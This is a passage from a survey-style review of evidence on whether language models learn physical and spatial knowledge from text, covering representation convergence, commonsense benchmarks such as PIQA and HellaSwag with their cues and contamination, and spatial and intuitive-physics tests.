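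Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's vector for a word was closer to a synonym or an antonym. BERT scored highest overall, at 72%, ahead of all the newer and larger models tested. Models often placed "dry" closer to "wet" than to "waterless", probably because "dry" and "wet" are both common words. A model can answer questions correctly without placing opposites far apart, so this test is a poor measure of what a model knows.

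In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of text and later connected them to a vision system. The models' ability to reason about images came mostly from text that involves reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing. Descriptions of the visible world also helped, but adding more soon made little difference. Recognising what was in an image depended more on the vision system and the visual training. Text can therefore teach a model much of what it needs to reason about images before it receives any, but it can't replace the part of the system that processes pixels.

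### Whether text and image models converge

Some researchers think that models trained on text and models trained on images come to represent things in similar ways. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a philosophical paper about language models and meaning, reports that the two kinds of model seem to arrange their vectors more similarly as they get larger. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo et al. (2022) found that a single linear map was enough to pass information from an image model to a language model. They trained only the map, not the language model, and the combined system could describe pictures competitively.

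Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a general explanation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argued that because an image and a sentence can record the same event, models that learn to predict either kind of record well should come to represent the same underlying reality, and represent it more closely as they get larger and learn more tasks. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the objects behind them.

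To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used about a thousand pictures with captions. For each pair *i*, they found the *k* captions most similar to its caption according to a language model, and the *k* pictures most similar to its picture according to an image model. If *T*ᵢ and *V*ᵢ are the two sets of neighbours, the score is

*m* = average over all pairs of |*T*ᵢ ∩ *V*ᵢ| / *k*

The score is 1 if the two models always choose the same neighbours. With *k* = 10 and a thousand pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only about 0.16. This is far above chance, but on average the models agreed on fewer than two of the ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was mostly noise or a real difference between the models.

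In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. Some measures, for example, show similarity even between random vectors if the vectors are long and there are few test items. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled which items were paired and compared the real scores with the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. Text and image models still placed the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

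The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. Both kinds of model put pictures or captions of dogs near those of other dogs, but they may differ in how they represent the relationships among other things. The captions also limit what the test can detect, because people wrote them to describe the pictures. If two models represent a captioned photograph of a cup on a table in similar ways, the similarity may extend only to what the writer mentioned. Huh and colleagues accepted that different kinds of data can contain different information, and that models can converge completely only on what the data have in common. Most of these tests also used still pictures, so they provide little evidence about how either kind of model represents movement.

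### When a model has information but does not use it

In the Othello experiments, researchers edited the network's representation of the board to test whether the network used the information a probe could read. This is harder to do with everyday knowledge, but researchers can compare how a model behaves with and without being asked for a particular kind of information.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, to list the properties, situations or associations that came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". For each noun, they measured how many answers involved the senses or movement, feelings, social life, or only an association between words, and compared the results with those of people in an earlier study. The best model had an average correlation of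 0.37 with people, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Models gave more word associations than people and fewer answers about feelings.

The researchers then asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, movement and emotion. This time the best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated limit of 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on the ratings but not reliably better on the lists. The models could therefore supply much of the information when asked for it, but when they were free to answer in any way, they didn't draw on it as people do.

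Chlapanis and colleagues also separated the activations of Google's Gemma models into simpler components, and found some that tracked sensory, motor and social content. Strengthening one of these components made the model list more properties of that kind, which shows that the components can influence what the model writes. A probe alone could not show this. The result does not show that the models were making mistakes before, because "law" is a good answer to "justice". But a model that gives advice about a kitchen needs to account for a hot handle without a reminder.

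### Why a map of colours is not a colour

Suppose a model's map of colour similarities were perfect. Let **x**ᵢ be the position of colour *i* on the map. We can rotate the map with a matrix *R* and shift it by **b** without changing any distance:

|(*R***x**ᵢ + **b**) − (*R***x**ⱼ + **b**)| = |**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ|

The distances alone therefore cannot determine the map's orientation. This is why GPT-3 could handle Patel and Pavlick's rotated worlds as well as the original ones: the relations between colour words fit both. Real colour space is less regular than a sphere, so some rotations would put colours where no visible colour exists. But even if only one orientation were possible, the map would record only which colours are alike, not how any of them looks, so someone who had lived in a black-and-white room could memorise it and still be surprised by how red looks.

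Researchers disagree about how much this matters for meaning. Piantadosi and Hill hold that relations between concepts make up much of their meaning, and a map of colours consists of such relations. Harnad argues in *Language writ large* that language models completely lack the sensorimotor connection people have between words and things. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes approaching the dispute empirically. If there are no measurable differences in how a grounded model and a text-only model represent something, there is little reason to think grounding matters for the question under study.

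For practical tasks, a text-only model may need little extra data to connect what it has learned to the physical world. A model with a good map of colours could use a few labelled camera readings to work out how the rest of the map fits the readings, much as GPT-3 did with typed numbers. It could then pick out ripe tomatoes without knowing what red looks like. This approach would work less well for movement, because a few labelled examples can only orient a map the model already has, and Xu and colleagues found that models' ratings of bodily actions often matched people's poorly.

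## Physical commonsense question sets and what a high score shows

A model can rate the feel and taste of lemons much as people do and still pick the wrong tool for a job. To test practical choices, researchers use multiple-choice questions about physical commonsense, the everyday knowledge of how objects and materials behave and what people can use them for. Language models used to score far below people on some of these tests but have since nearly matched them. The scores suggest that text contains the knowledge LeCun thinks it lacks, though a model can also earn points in ways that have little to do with the physical world.

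### PIQA

In *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) asked whether a system can answer everyday physical questions without experiencing the physical world. They expected text to be a poor source of this knowledge because of reporting bias. Hardly anyone writes, for example, that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. Each PIQA question gives a household goal and two possible solutions. For making a hard-shelled taco, the correct solution is to "put seasoned beef, cheese, and lettuce into the hard shell". The wrong one only changes "into" to "onto".

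The researchers first asked paid workers to think up tasks and tools freely, but they kept returning to forks, knives and hammers. The researchers then gave each worker a page from Instructables, a website of do-it-yourself projects, as inspiration. The worker wrote a goal, a solution and a "trick", a similar solution that would fail. Other workers answered the questions, and the researchers discarded those that caused too much disagreement, including some that required expert knowledge. In about 60% of the remaining questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

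A program called AFLite then removed questions with easy cues. The researchers trained BERT on 5,000 questions and used it to convert each of the others into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data, used these numbers to pick the correct solution, and AFLite discarded the questions they got right easily. This left more than 16,000 questions for training and about 5,000 for testing.

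People scored 94.9% on PIQA, but their answers were decided by majority vote among workers who had passed a qualifying test, so a typical person working alone might do worse. After training on PIQA questions, the original GPT scored 69.2%, BERT 66.8% and RoBERTa 77.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT probably came last because the questions had been filtered to remove those it found easy.

Bisk and colleagues predicted that someone might match human scores by training a model heavily on similar questions, and wrote that this was "very much *not the point*". But two years later, a text-only model beat RoBERTa without any training on PIQA. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) reported that DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, scored 80.5% on the public validation questions, compared with RoBERTa's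 79.2%. From the trend across model sizes, they estimated that human-level scores on three of their four commonsense tests would require at least 100 trillion parameters. But Google's Gemma 3 12B, with less than a twentieth of Gopher's parameters, scored 86.4% on PIQA in an audit by Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (first titled *What the HellaSwag?*). Unlike Gopher, Gemma 3 has also learned from images.

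There is no clear date when PIQA stopped distinguishing between models, and researchers still use it to compare small open ones. But it is of little use for comparing models that score near the human level. With 1,838 validation questions, a score of 95% has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,838), or about 0.5 percentage points, so two models whose scores differ by one point may be equally good.

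### HellaSwag

HellaSwag replaced a test called SWAG, which asked models to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. According to *HellaSwag* (2019), people scored 88% on SWAG and the best models scored under 60% when it came out, but BERT soon passed 86%. HellaSwag uses the openings of video captions and of articles from the instruction website WikiHow, each with four possible endings. In one question, a woman with a bucket is trying to bathe a dog that keeps running around. The correct ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.

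The original GPT wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings. A filter kept those that models of the time failed to identify as wrong, and people then checked the questions. People scored about 95%, and the best models less than 50%. By 2022 the best model had reached 94%, compared with 96% for people, according to *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (2022). Its developers had trained it on six sets of commonsense questions, including HellaSwag's. So within three years the test had lost most of its power to distinguish between the best models, at least when developers trained them on similar questions.

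### Answering without the question

An answer-only baseline is the score a model gets when it sees the possible answers but not the question. If the answers contain no cues, this score should be close to the score from guessing. The table compares the two scores for Gopher, which Li, Kuncoro and colleagues tested, and for Gemma 3 12B, which Chizhov and colleagues tested. WinoGrande asks what a pronoun in a sentence refers to.

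| Test (score from guessing) | Gopher, full question | Gopher, answers only | Gemma 3 12B, full question | Gemma 3 12B, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (50%) | 80.5% | 73.2% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| HellaSwag (25%) | 79.1% | 57.0% | 79.2% | 64.6% |
| WinoGrande (50%) | 71.1% | 50.8% | 58.9% | 49.8% |

Li, Kuncoro and colleagues found that choices such as the wording of the prompt can change a score by up to 19 percentage points, so comparisons between the two models are rough. But both models kept most of their advantage over guessing on PIQA when the goal was missing, and only WinoGrande passed the check.

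It is tempting to subtract the answer-only score from the full score and treat the difference as knowledge, but this is too harsh. Suppose a model scores 65% on a two-choice test from the answers alone. If cues settle a share *k* of the questions and the model guesses the rest, then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.65, so *k* = 0.30

If it scores 90% with the full questions and still gets that 30% right, it must be scoring (0.90 − 0.30)/0.70, or about 86%, on the others. Correcting for a baseline of 65% would therefore lower a score of 90% only slightly.

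PIQA's baseline casts more doubt on what a high score shows. By the same calculation, Gemma 3 could be answering 54% of the questions from cues alone, in which case it would be getting about 70% of the others right, not far above guessing. Chizhov and colleagues also report that the model made the same choice with and without the goal on 81.3% of questions. Since its score rose by 9.3 points with the goal, adding the goal must have changed about 14% of its answers from wrong to right and about 5% from right to wrong. The assumption that the model still gets cue-settled questions right when given the goal is therefore only approximately true.

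HellaSwag gives a better result for a text-only model with published training data. OLMo 2, with 32 billion parameters, scored about 87% when shown the opening of each question and 65% when shown only the four possible endings. Cues in the endings could settle 53% of the questions, with guesses on the others bringing the score to 65%. With the opening, the model would then have answered 72% of those other questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

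Some cues, such as the length of an ending, clearly have nothing to do with common sense. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, chose correctly on 72% of HellaSwag questions whose correct ending was the longest, but only 59% of the others. Other cues depend on the knowledge PIQA is supposed to test. One wrong solution for making an outdoor pillow is to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band. A model can reject this without seeing the goal if it has learned that tin cans can't be tied shut. But choosing between pressing an iPad's volume button and its lock button requires knowing the goal. The answer-only score therefore overstates how much a model's accuracy depends on superficial cues, by an amount that nobody has measured.

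### Faulty questions

Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. The model found language errors in 24% of the correct endings, and in at least one wrong ending in 69% of the questions. In 85% of the questions, some of the wrong endings were wildly implausible, such as one that recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

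Such faults can raise or lower a score. Llama 3.2 1B got 62% of all the questions right, 65% of those with language errors in the wrong endings and 54% of those with errors in the correct one. Faults also limit how high a meaningful score can go. Gemini judged that 8.0% of the questions had more than one correct ending, and that 1.1% had the wrong ending marked as best. If these groups don't overlap, a flawless judge who picked at random between two good endings would lose 4 points on the first group and about 1 on the second, and score about 95%. If a model scored 98%, the extra points would probably come from cues or memorised answers.

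The audit of PIQA found language errors in 13% of the correct solutions and 34% of the wrong ones, a difference that a model could use as a cue to the correct solution. Bisk and colleagues had already found that some of RoBERTa's apparent mistakes were correct answers that required a web search to verify.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 open models on four commonsense tests and on cleaned-up versions of them, including a filtered HellaSwag and a reworded PIQA. The new versions ranked the models in mostly the same order and were no better at predicting the models' results on eight other tasks, such as tracking physical changes through a short story. The original scores did help predict results on the story task for unfamiliar families of models. But after the researchers controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests of other abilities,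 no link between a commonsense test and another task remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, they could easily have missed a real link.

### Questions that appear in the training text

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data. Estimates of how much it matters for PIQA depend on how researchers detect it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), flagged 29% of the questions as possibly contaminated, and the model scored 3 points lower on the rest. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) found that both the goal and the solution overlapped with the training data for only 93 of the 1,838 validation questions (5%). This stricter count is more relevant because a goal without its solution doesn't reveal the answer.

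Estimates of the effect on scores vary just as much. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) estimated that contamination raised the largest Llama 1 model's scores on both PIQA and HellaSwag by at least 10 points. For Llama 2, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) flagged about 8% of HellaSwag's questions as contaminated, close to Meta's own count. The largest model scored about 7 points higher on the flagged questions, which would raise its overall score by only about 0.6 points.

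We can calculate what a given amount of memorisation could explain. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of a test, always answers those questions correctly and scores 95% overall. Its score *a* on the rest satisfies

0.20 + 0.80*a* = 0.95, so *a* = 0.9375

The model still gets nearly 94% of the other questions right. It would need to have memorised 90% of the questions on a two-choice test for its score on the rest to be no better than guessing. So contamination at the level researchers usually report can't explain all of a high score.

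But different problems can inflate the same score. If the model could also use cues to answer 54% of the questions it had not memorised, as Gemma 3 might on PIQA, its score on the remaining questions would be 86%. Each further shortcut would lower that score again, so controlling for contamination alone is not enough.

Gopher's developers tried to rule out contamination by removing documents that overlapped significantly with the tests. The model still scored 80.5% on PIQA, and 73.2% when given only the possible solutions, without the goals. It therefore probably chose solutions without the goals by their wording or plausibility, not because it had read them before.

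A model can also become familiar with a kind of question without having seen the particular one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this task contamination. Removing test questions from the training data does not prevent it. In the paper's example, a model that has seen only three school mathematics problems may need real reasoning to solve a fourth, but one that has trained on ten thousand may solve the next by completing a familiar pattern.

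### Familiar phrases

The right answer to a new question is often what people usually write. For example, RoBERTa correctly answered that paper liners protect a muffin pan better than grease and flour, and Bisk and colleagues thought such models had probably seen this typical advice. It got wrong that you remove a strawberry's stem with a straw by pushing the straw in from the bottom, and that slices of a glue stick can serve as feet for a coaster.

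Questions whose solutions differ by a single word reveal the same weakness. RoBERTa got 90% of these right when the word was "spoon", 75% when it was "water" and 66% when it was "freeze". When the word was "before", "after", "top" or "bottom", it did little better than chance. A spoon has a few typical uses that writers mention often, but the right order of two steps depends on the task.

Reversed questions are a good way to expose reliance on phrases. Yang and colleagues tested BERT on a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase because the trophy is too big, with "big" left out. BERT gave "small" a probability of 0.25 and "big" 0.23. When the sentence gave the suitcase's size as the reason instead, BERT gave "big" 0.28 and "small" 0.22. It preferred the wrong word both times, though only slightly. A model that always preferred "big" would get the first sentence right and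 the second wrong, so it would get full marks on a test that contained only the first.

Rewording questions can also change how models rank. In tests by Gevers and Daelemans, models ranked noticeably differently on WinoWhat, a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, than on the original. WinoGrande scores correlated at 0.88 with scores on a task about people's false beliefs, but WinoWhat scores correlated at only 0.35. Either WinoGrande's original wording affected the results, or the paraphrases introduced new difficulties. The ranking on PIQA stayed much the same after rewording, but this doesn't show that the models still answered correctly, because the ranking would also stay the same if every model's score fell by 20 points.

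### Tests with fewer shortcuts

*PROST* (2021) was an early attempt to test physical reasoning more systematically. According to *POSQA* (2023), it has 18,736 multiple-choice questions on ten physical concepts, all generated from 14 templates. The templates let researchers change one object or one word at a time, whereas PIQA's questions cover thousands of unrelated household situations. The models of 2021 did badly when a question asked for the least likely object instead of the most likely one.

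*NEWTON* (2023) separates knowing a fact from using it. Its 160,000 questions cover more than 700 everyday objects. Some ask directly about a property such as hardness, some require the model to apply a stated property, and others describe a situation without naming the property that matters.

The best recent evidence comes from *Global PIQA* (2025), to which more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries contributed. For one part of the test, they wrote 100 two-choice questions in each of 136 language varieties. About 60% of these depend on local culture, such as foods, festivals or customs. For another part, they translated 103 new four-choice questions with few cultural references into 131 varieties. Most groups wrote their questions without help from language models, and native speakers checked every question. However, a check by a few speakers doesn't measure how well people score on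 the test, so it is unclear how close to 100% an average speaker would get.

The researchers tested commercial systems from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some averaged over 90% across languages on both parts. Gemma 4 31B, the best open model, averaged 82.4% on the translated questions and 84.9% on the others. On the translated questions, it scored 88.1% for European languages but only 60.5% for sub-Saharan African languages.

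The translated questions cover the same physical facts in every language, so these gaps mostly reflect how well a model processes the language. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best score was 33%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The results for Lingala, a Central African language, are more relevant to LeCun's argument. The best score was 92% on the translated questions but 72% on the locally written ones, even though those had only two options. The models apparently processed Lingala well but had less information about life where people speak it. This is probably because communities often share everyday knowledge that nobody has put on the web, but the local questions may also have been harder.

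New questions can still contain cues to the right answer. Gemma 3 12B scored 84.6% on the English part of Global PIQA, and 79.7% without seeing the prompts. With only about 100 questions, this difference could be due to chance. Some of the wrong answers, such as tying a tin can shut, may be impossible whatever the prompt, so the model may have used real knowledge to reject them. A better test would pair two prompts with the same two answers, so that each answer is right once. Without the prompt, a model could then do no better than guess.

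### When a score is evidence of understanding

People usually say someone understands why a taco filling goes into the shell if they can explain it, answer new, reworded questions about it, and say what would change if the shell were flat. A teacher doesn't ask more of a student. A model that stays accurate on new, reworded and reversed questions meets the same standard. Critics can still argue, as Harnad does, that the model's words lack a connection to things, but they would then need to name an ability the model lacks as a result.

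The available results only partly meet this standard. The commercial systems did very well on Global PIQA's new questions, but they learned from images as well as text. Gopher and OLMo 2 learned from text alone, but their scores come from tests with strong cues. Even after a generous allowance for those cues, OLMo 2 does far better than guessing, so text is unlikely to lack most everyday physical facts. The results do not show how reliably a text-only model can apply those facts to unfamiliar situations.

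If a model scored much lower on reworded or reversed questions that people still find easy, that would be evidence against understanding. Researchers can measure this by giving credit only when a model gets both versions of a question right. On two-choice questions, a model that guesses would get both right 25% of the time. A model that always picks the more familiar phrase would score 50% on the individual questions but zero on the pairs. A model that gets 95% of the individual questions right must get at least 90% of the pairs right, because each mistake can affect only one pair.

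It would also count against a model if it accepted a bad solution whenever the good one was missing. When Chizhov and colleagues replaced PIQA's correct solutions with "none of the above", Gemma 3 12B chose the new option in only about 8% of the cases where it had previously been right. In the rest, it chose a solution it had previously rejected. The model may simply avoid that phrase because test-writers often use it for a wrong answer. But a person who knew that a tin can cannot be tied shut would not recommend making a pillow from one just because a trash bag was no longer an option. Wu and colleagues note that models with high scores often make mistakes after small changes to a question, as in their car-wash problem.

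## Tests of spatial reasoning and intuitive physics

Written descriptions of scenes test what a model learned from text better than photographs or videos do. A sentence about a cup on a table already identifies the objects and states the relation between them, so the model only has to reason about that relation. A model given a photograph must first find the objects and judge where they are, and it may fail at this even if it knows everything relevant about cups. Failure on a picture therefore reveals little about what the model learned from text unless the model also fails on an accurate description of the same scene.

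Spatial tests also avoid a weakness of question sets such as PIQA, whose answers a model may have memorised. A program can generate new mazes and maps with known answers.

### The same tasks in words and pictures

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2024) turns classic experiments on people and animals into 15 tests, called SPACE. In five of them, the model follows a walk through a virtual environment with pictures on the walls as landmarks. It then points to landmarks, estimates distances, chooses the correct sketch map, retraces the route and looks for a shortcut that the walk did not show. The other ten involve smaller arrangements, such as a shape to rotate or a maze seen from above. All the tests except one about the water level in a tilted container also have a text version, in which grids of typed characters replace the images.

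The table compares the scores of people and GPT-4o, one of the best models of 2024. Guessing would score 25% on each task except the maze, where it would score about zero. For the two tasks based on a walk, the image scores come from first-person video.

| Task | GPT-4o, text | People, text | GPT-4o, images | People, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find every copy of a target in a grid | 99% | 96% | 70% | 95% |
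| Imagine the view from another position | 56% | 75% | 27% | 80% |
| Choose the correct map after a walk | 47% | 67% | 33% | 97% |
| Point to a landmark after a walk | 29% | 67% | 32% | 83% |
| Find the way through a maze | 22% | not tested | 10% | not tested |

GPT-4o did very well when it only had to read a typed grid, and much worse when it had to combine several positions. It scored close to chance on pointing in either form of presentation. People, who had to work without pen and paper, scored 16 points lower on pointing when the maps were typed.

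Some of SPACE's pairs of text and picture tests are less well matched. In the text version of mental rotation, the model rotates a flat grid of numbers, while the picture version shows three-dimensional shapes. GPT-4o scored 42% on the flat grids, compared with 90% for people.

Mistral 123B, a text-only model, averaged 60.5% on the smaller-scale written tasks, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o. A model trained without images could therefore do about as well on these tasks as the leading models of the time.

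### One problem, step by step

SPACE's perspective-taking test asks what someone would see from a given position. Here is one of its typed grids, with dots for the empty cells:

```
.  3  .  .
1  6  .  .
.  7  2  .
.  4  8  .
```

The model must imagine standing at 7 and facing 2, and give the clockwise angle to 1. The options are −115, 165, −135 and −75 degrees, where a negative angle means a turn to the left. If the top of the grid is north, the solution takes four steps:

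1. The 7 is in the second column and third row.
2. The 2 is one column to the right in the same row, so the viewer faces east.
3. The 1 is one column to the left of the 7 and one row up, so it lies to the northwest.
4. A clockwise turn from east to northwest is 225 degrees, which is the same as −135.

If a model mistakenly places the 1 in the top row, the 1 would be one column left and two rows up, at an angle of about −117 degrees, and the model would choose −115. If the model instead places the 1 in the third row, directly behind the viewer, the angle is 180 degrees and the closest option is 165. In both cases every later step is correct, so checking the arithmetic would not expose the mistake.

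Longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability *r* and any mistake spoils the answer, the chance of solving a problem with *n* steps is *r*ⁿ. For 20 steps, this is 36% when *r* is 0.95 and 82% when *r* is 0.99. A model that nearly always gets single steps right can therefore still score low on long problems. Models that notice and correct their mistakes would do better than this formula predicts.

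To check whether models could read the inputs, Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked simple questions about the perspective-taking scenes, such as which objects were present and whether one was to the left of another. GPT-4o answered 97% of these correctly for typed grids and 92% for pictures, so most of its mistakes on the typed version of the perspective-taking test must have come after it had read the grid.

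The check is less convincing for pictures, because a model might know that the apple is left of the dog and still misjudge the apple's position by enough to confuse −115 degrees with −135. It is weaker still for the walks. GPT-4o identified the movement between two consecutive first-person views only 59% of the time, and a walk consists of dozens of views, so even with perfect reasoning the model would soon have lost track of where it was. The researchers attribute the failures to a lack of spatial cognition. Their evidence supports this for typed grids, but perceptual errors could explain much of the failure on first-person video.

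### When a picture makes things worse

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?*, compared text with images in another set of tests, SpatialEval. Each problem came as text, as an image or as both, and either form contained everything needed to solve it. One task gives a map of invented shops, or a list of facts such as which shop is southeast of which. Another gives a maze with a marked path and asks, for example, how many turns the path makes. A third uses a grid of animals, and a fourth uses real photographs with very long captions.

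Most open models scored close to chance on the maps and mazes when they received only images. Text did not help much on those tasks, but it did on the animal grids. Mistral-7B scored 62.1% on the grids from text, while LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, which adds vision to the same language model, scored 47.1% from images. When models received both text and images, the image often lowered their scores. LLaVA-1.6-34B gained 20.1 points on the animal grids when the researchers removed the image, and another model gained 6.5 points on the mazes when they replaced the image with random noise. Commercial models also did better with text. GPT-4V's score on the animal grids rose by 25.6 points when it received a description along with the image.

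Wang and colleagues suggest that such models first translate an image into something like language, and that this translation is worse than a description written for the purpose. The written description also makes the task easier, because a typed row such as "elephant | cat | giraffe" already shows the division into cells and gives the name of each animal.

In one of their results, most vision models beat the language models they were built from even when both received only text, which favours training on images. Later evidence is mixed. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) found no clear link between visual training and reasoning about typed coordinate grids. On navigation, the vision model Pixtral beat its text-only counterpart, Mistral, but the text-only Qwen beat its vision version. All four vision models did better than their text-only counterparts at composing structures, so visual training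 may help with some problems and not others.

Two papers from 2026 still find that models' scores depend heavily on how a problem is presented. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of a set of puzzles from text, but 2.8% when it also received pictures of them. The drop was largest on the easier puzzles. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of small mazes when it received a list of which cells connect, but 34% when it received the same kind of maze as a grid. The most common mistake was to head straight for the exit, ignoring the walls. Scores also fell as the mazes grew from five cells across to nine.

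Models also have difficulty with realistic images. *SpatiaLab* (2026) tested them on 1,400 questions about properties such as depth, size and orientation. When models had to write their own answers, the best, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%, compared with 64.9% for people. *Spatial-DISE* (2025) tested 32 vision models and found that they trailed people most on problems that combine several steps and viewpoints. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems.

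### Longer reasoning and programs

A model can keep track of more positions if it writes each one out before using it. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps on the text versions of SpatialEval's maps and mazes. It compared four conventional models with five trained to reason at length before answering.

On mazes, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scored about 80%, while the other seven models scored between 40% and 50%. Three of those seven, including DeepSeek R1, were also reasoning models, but they did worse than Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model. On maps, o1 scored 83.8%, o3-mini scored about 4 points less, and the gap between these two and the other models was smaller than on mazes. Longer reasoning can therefore correct many of these errors, but not reliably. Balachandran and colleagues also found that an unusually long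 answer can indicate that a model is having difficulty. o3-mini could not process images when OpenAI released it, so its score suggests that a model can handle such mazes without image input, although OpenAI has not published its training data.

The researchers also let each model try every question five times and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. Maze scores rose by 15 to 25 points for most models. This is weak evidence that the models often find the right path but do so inconsistently, because each question has four options, and five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵).

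Writing a program should help with a different part of the problem, the calculation. A few lines of code can calculate the angle in the perspective-taking example, and a standard search procedure finds the shortest path through any maze. But a program works with whatever positions the model gives it. If the model enters the 1 in the top row, the program will return −117 degrees. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to identify the obstacles on typed maps, it was right 86% of the time, so even a perfect route-finding program would have received a faulty map in about one case in seven.

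### Impossible events

Intuitive physics is the ability to predict, without calculation, how objects will move, fall, collide or stay put. Babies have some of it before they can answer questions, so psychologists test for it by showing them possible and impossible events. If a baby looks longer at a ball that passes through a wall than at one that bounces off, the psychologists infer that the baby expected the wall to stop it.

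Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, adapted this method for computer models. Their videos test four principles: hidden objects continue to exist, objects keep their shape, they move along continuous paths, and they do not pass through each other. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in the way:

| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
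|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | possible | impossible |
| No brick | impossible | possible |

A system that looks only at the ball's movement, or only at whether there is a brick, gets half of the videos right, so it has to combine the two to do better. Pairing two prompts with the same two answers in a written test is the same precaution.

Some of the models in the study learn by predicting video. For these, the researchers replaced looking time with a measure of surprise, the size of the difference between the model's prediction *ẑ* and what actually follows, *z*:

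surprise = ‖*ẑ* − *z*‖

A model passes if its measured surprise is higher for the impossible video than for the matching possible one. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the underlying assumption that a model whose predictions reflect real physics will predict plausible videos better. A language model's penalty, −log *p*, similarly measures surprise at a word. The researchers instead asked multimodal language models whether each video was plausible.

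In a video test run by Bordes and colleagues, people scored 96.4%. The best video-prediction model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and the best multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model scores are generous because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. With about a thousand videos, the best of twelve independent runs of random guessing would score between 52% and 53%.

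V-JEPA 2 and its predecessor V-JEPA use the joint-embedding predictive architecture that LeCun prefers to language models. V-JEPA scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys test, which has much simpler scenes, but a version of it scored only 53.8% on IntPhys 2. Learning from video was not enough to give these models a general grasp of how objects behave. A multimodal model's failure on the same videos is therefore poor evidence that too much text in its training caused the failure, although these results do not show that models learn physics better from text than from video.

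Limited memory may explain some of the errors. In IntPhys 2's videos, obstacles hide objects or the camera turns away, so a model must retain information from earlier frames. The videos last about ten seconds, but the prediction models typically process only 16 to 32 frames at a time. A model might have learned that hidden objects continue to exist but still make errors because it has lost its record of a particular object.

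### Estimating size and speed

A model can recognise that an event is possible without knowing how fast anything moves. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiPhy*, tested this with 3,355 questions about short videos. Each question gives one real measurement, such as an object's size, and asks for another size, speed or acceleration. The solution uses the scale of the picture. If a car 4 metres long covers 200 pixels, then one pixel is

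γ = 4 m / 200 pixels = 0.02 m per pixel

and if the car moves 500 pixels a second, its speed is 500 × 0.02 = 10 metres a second. For objects that move towards or away from the camera, the question also gives their depth.

The score is the share of ten error tolerances, from 90% down to 5%, that an answer meets, so nearly right answers get partial credit. An estimate of 12.5 metres a second for the car is 25% too high, so it meets seven tolerances and scores 70%. An estimate of 100 metres a second scores zero.

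People averaged 55.6%. The best model, ChatGPT-5.1, scored 53.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 49.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.8%. The best models came close to the human average, but people had to judge distances by eye. A program that located the objects exactly could measure the distances in pixels and score far higher.

Li and colleagues then repeated 161 of the questions without the video. ChatGPT-5.1's score fell from 56.1% to 39.0%. The researchers describe such differences as mostly modest, although this one is almost a third of the model's score. The model could still reach 39.0% with one stated measurement and general knowledge of how big and fast things usually are, which is the kind of knowledge text contains. GPT-5 scored higher without the video (50.8%) than with it (34.2%).

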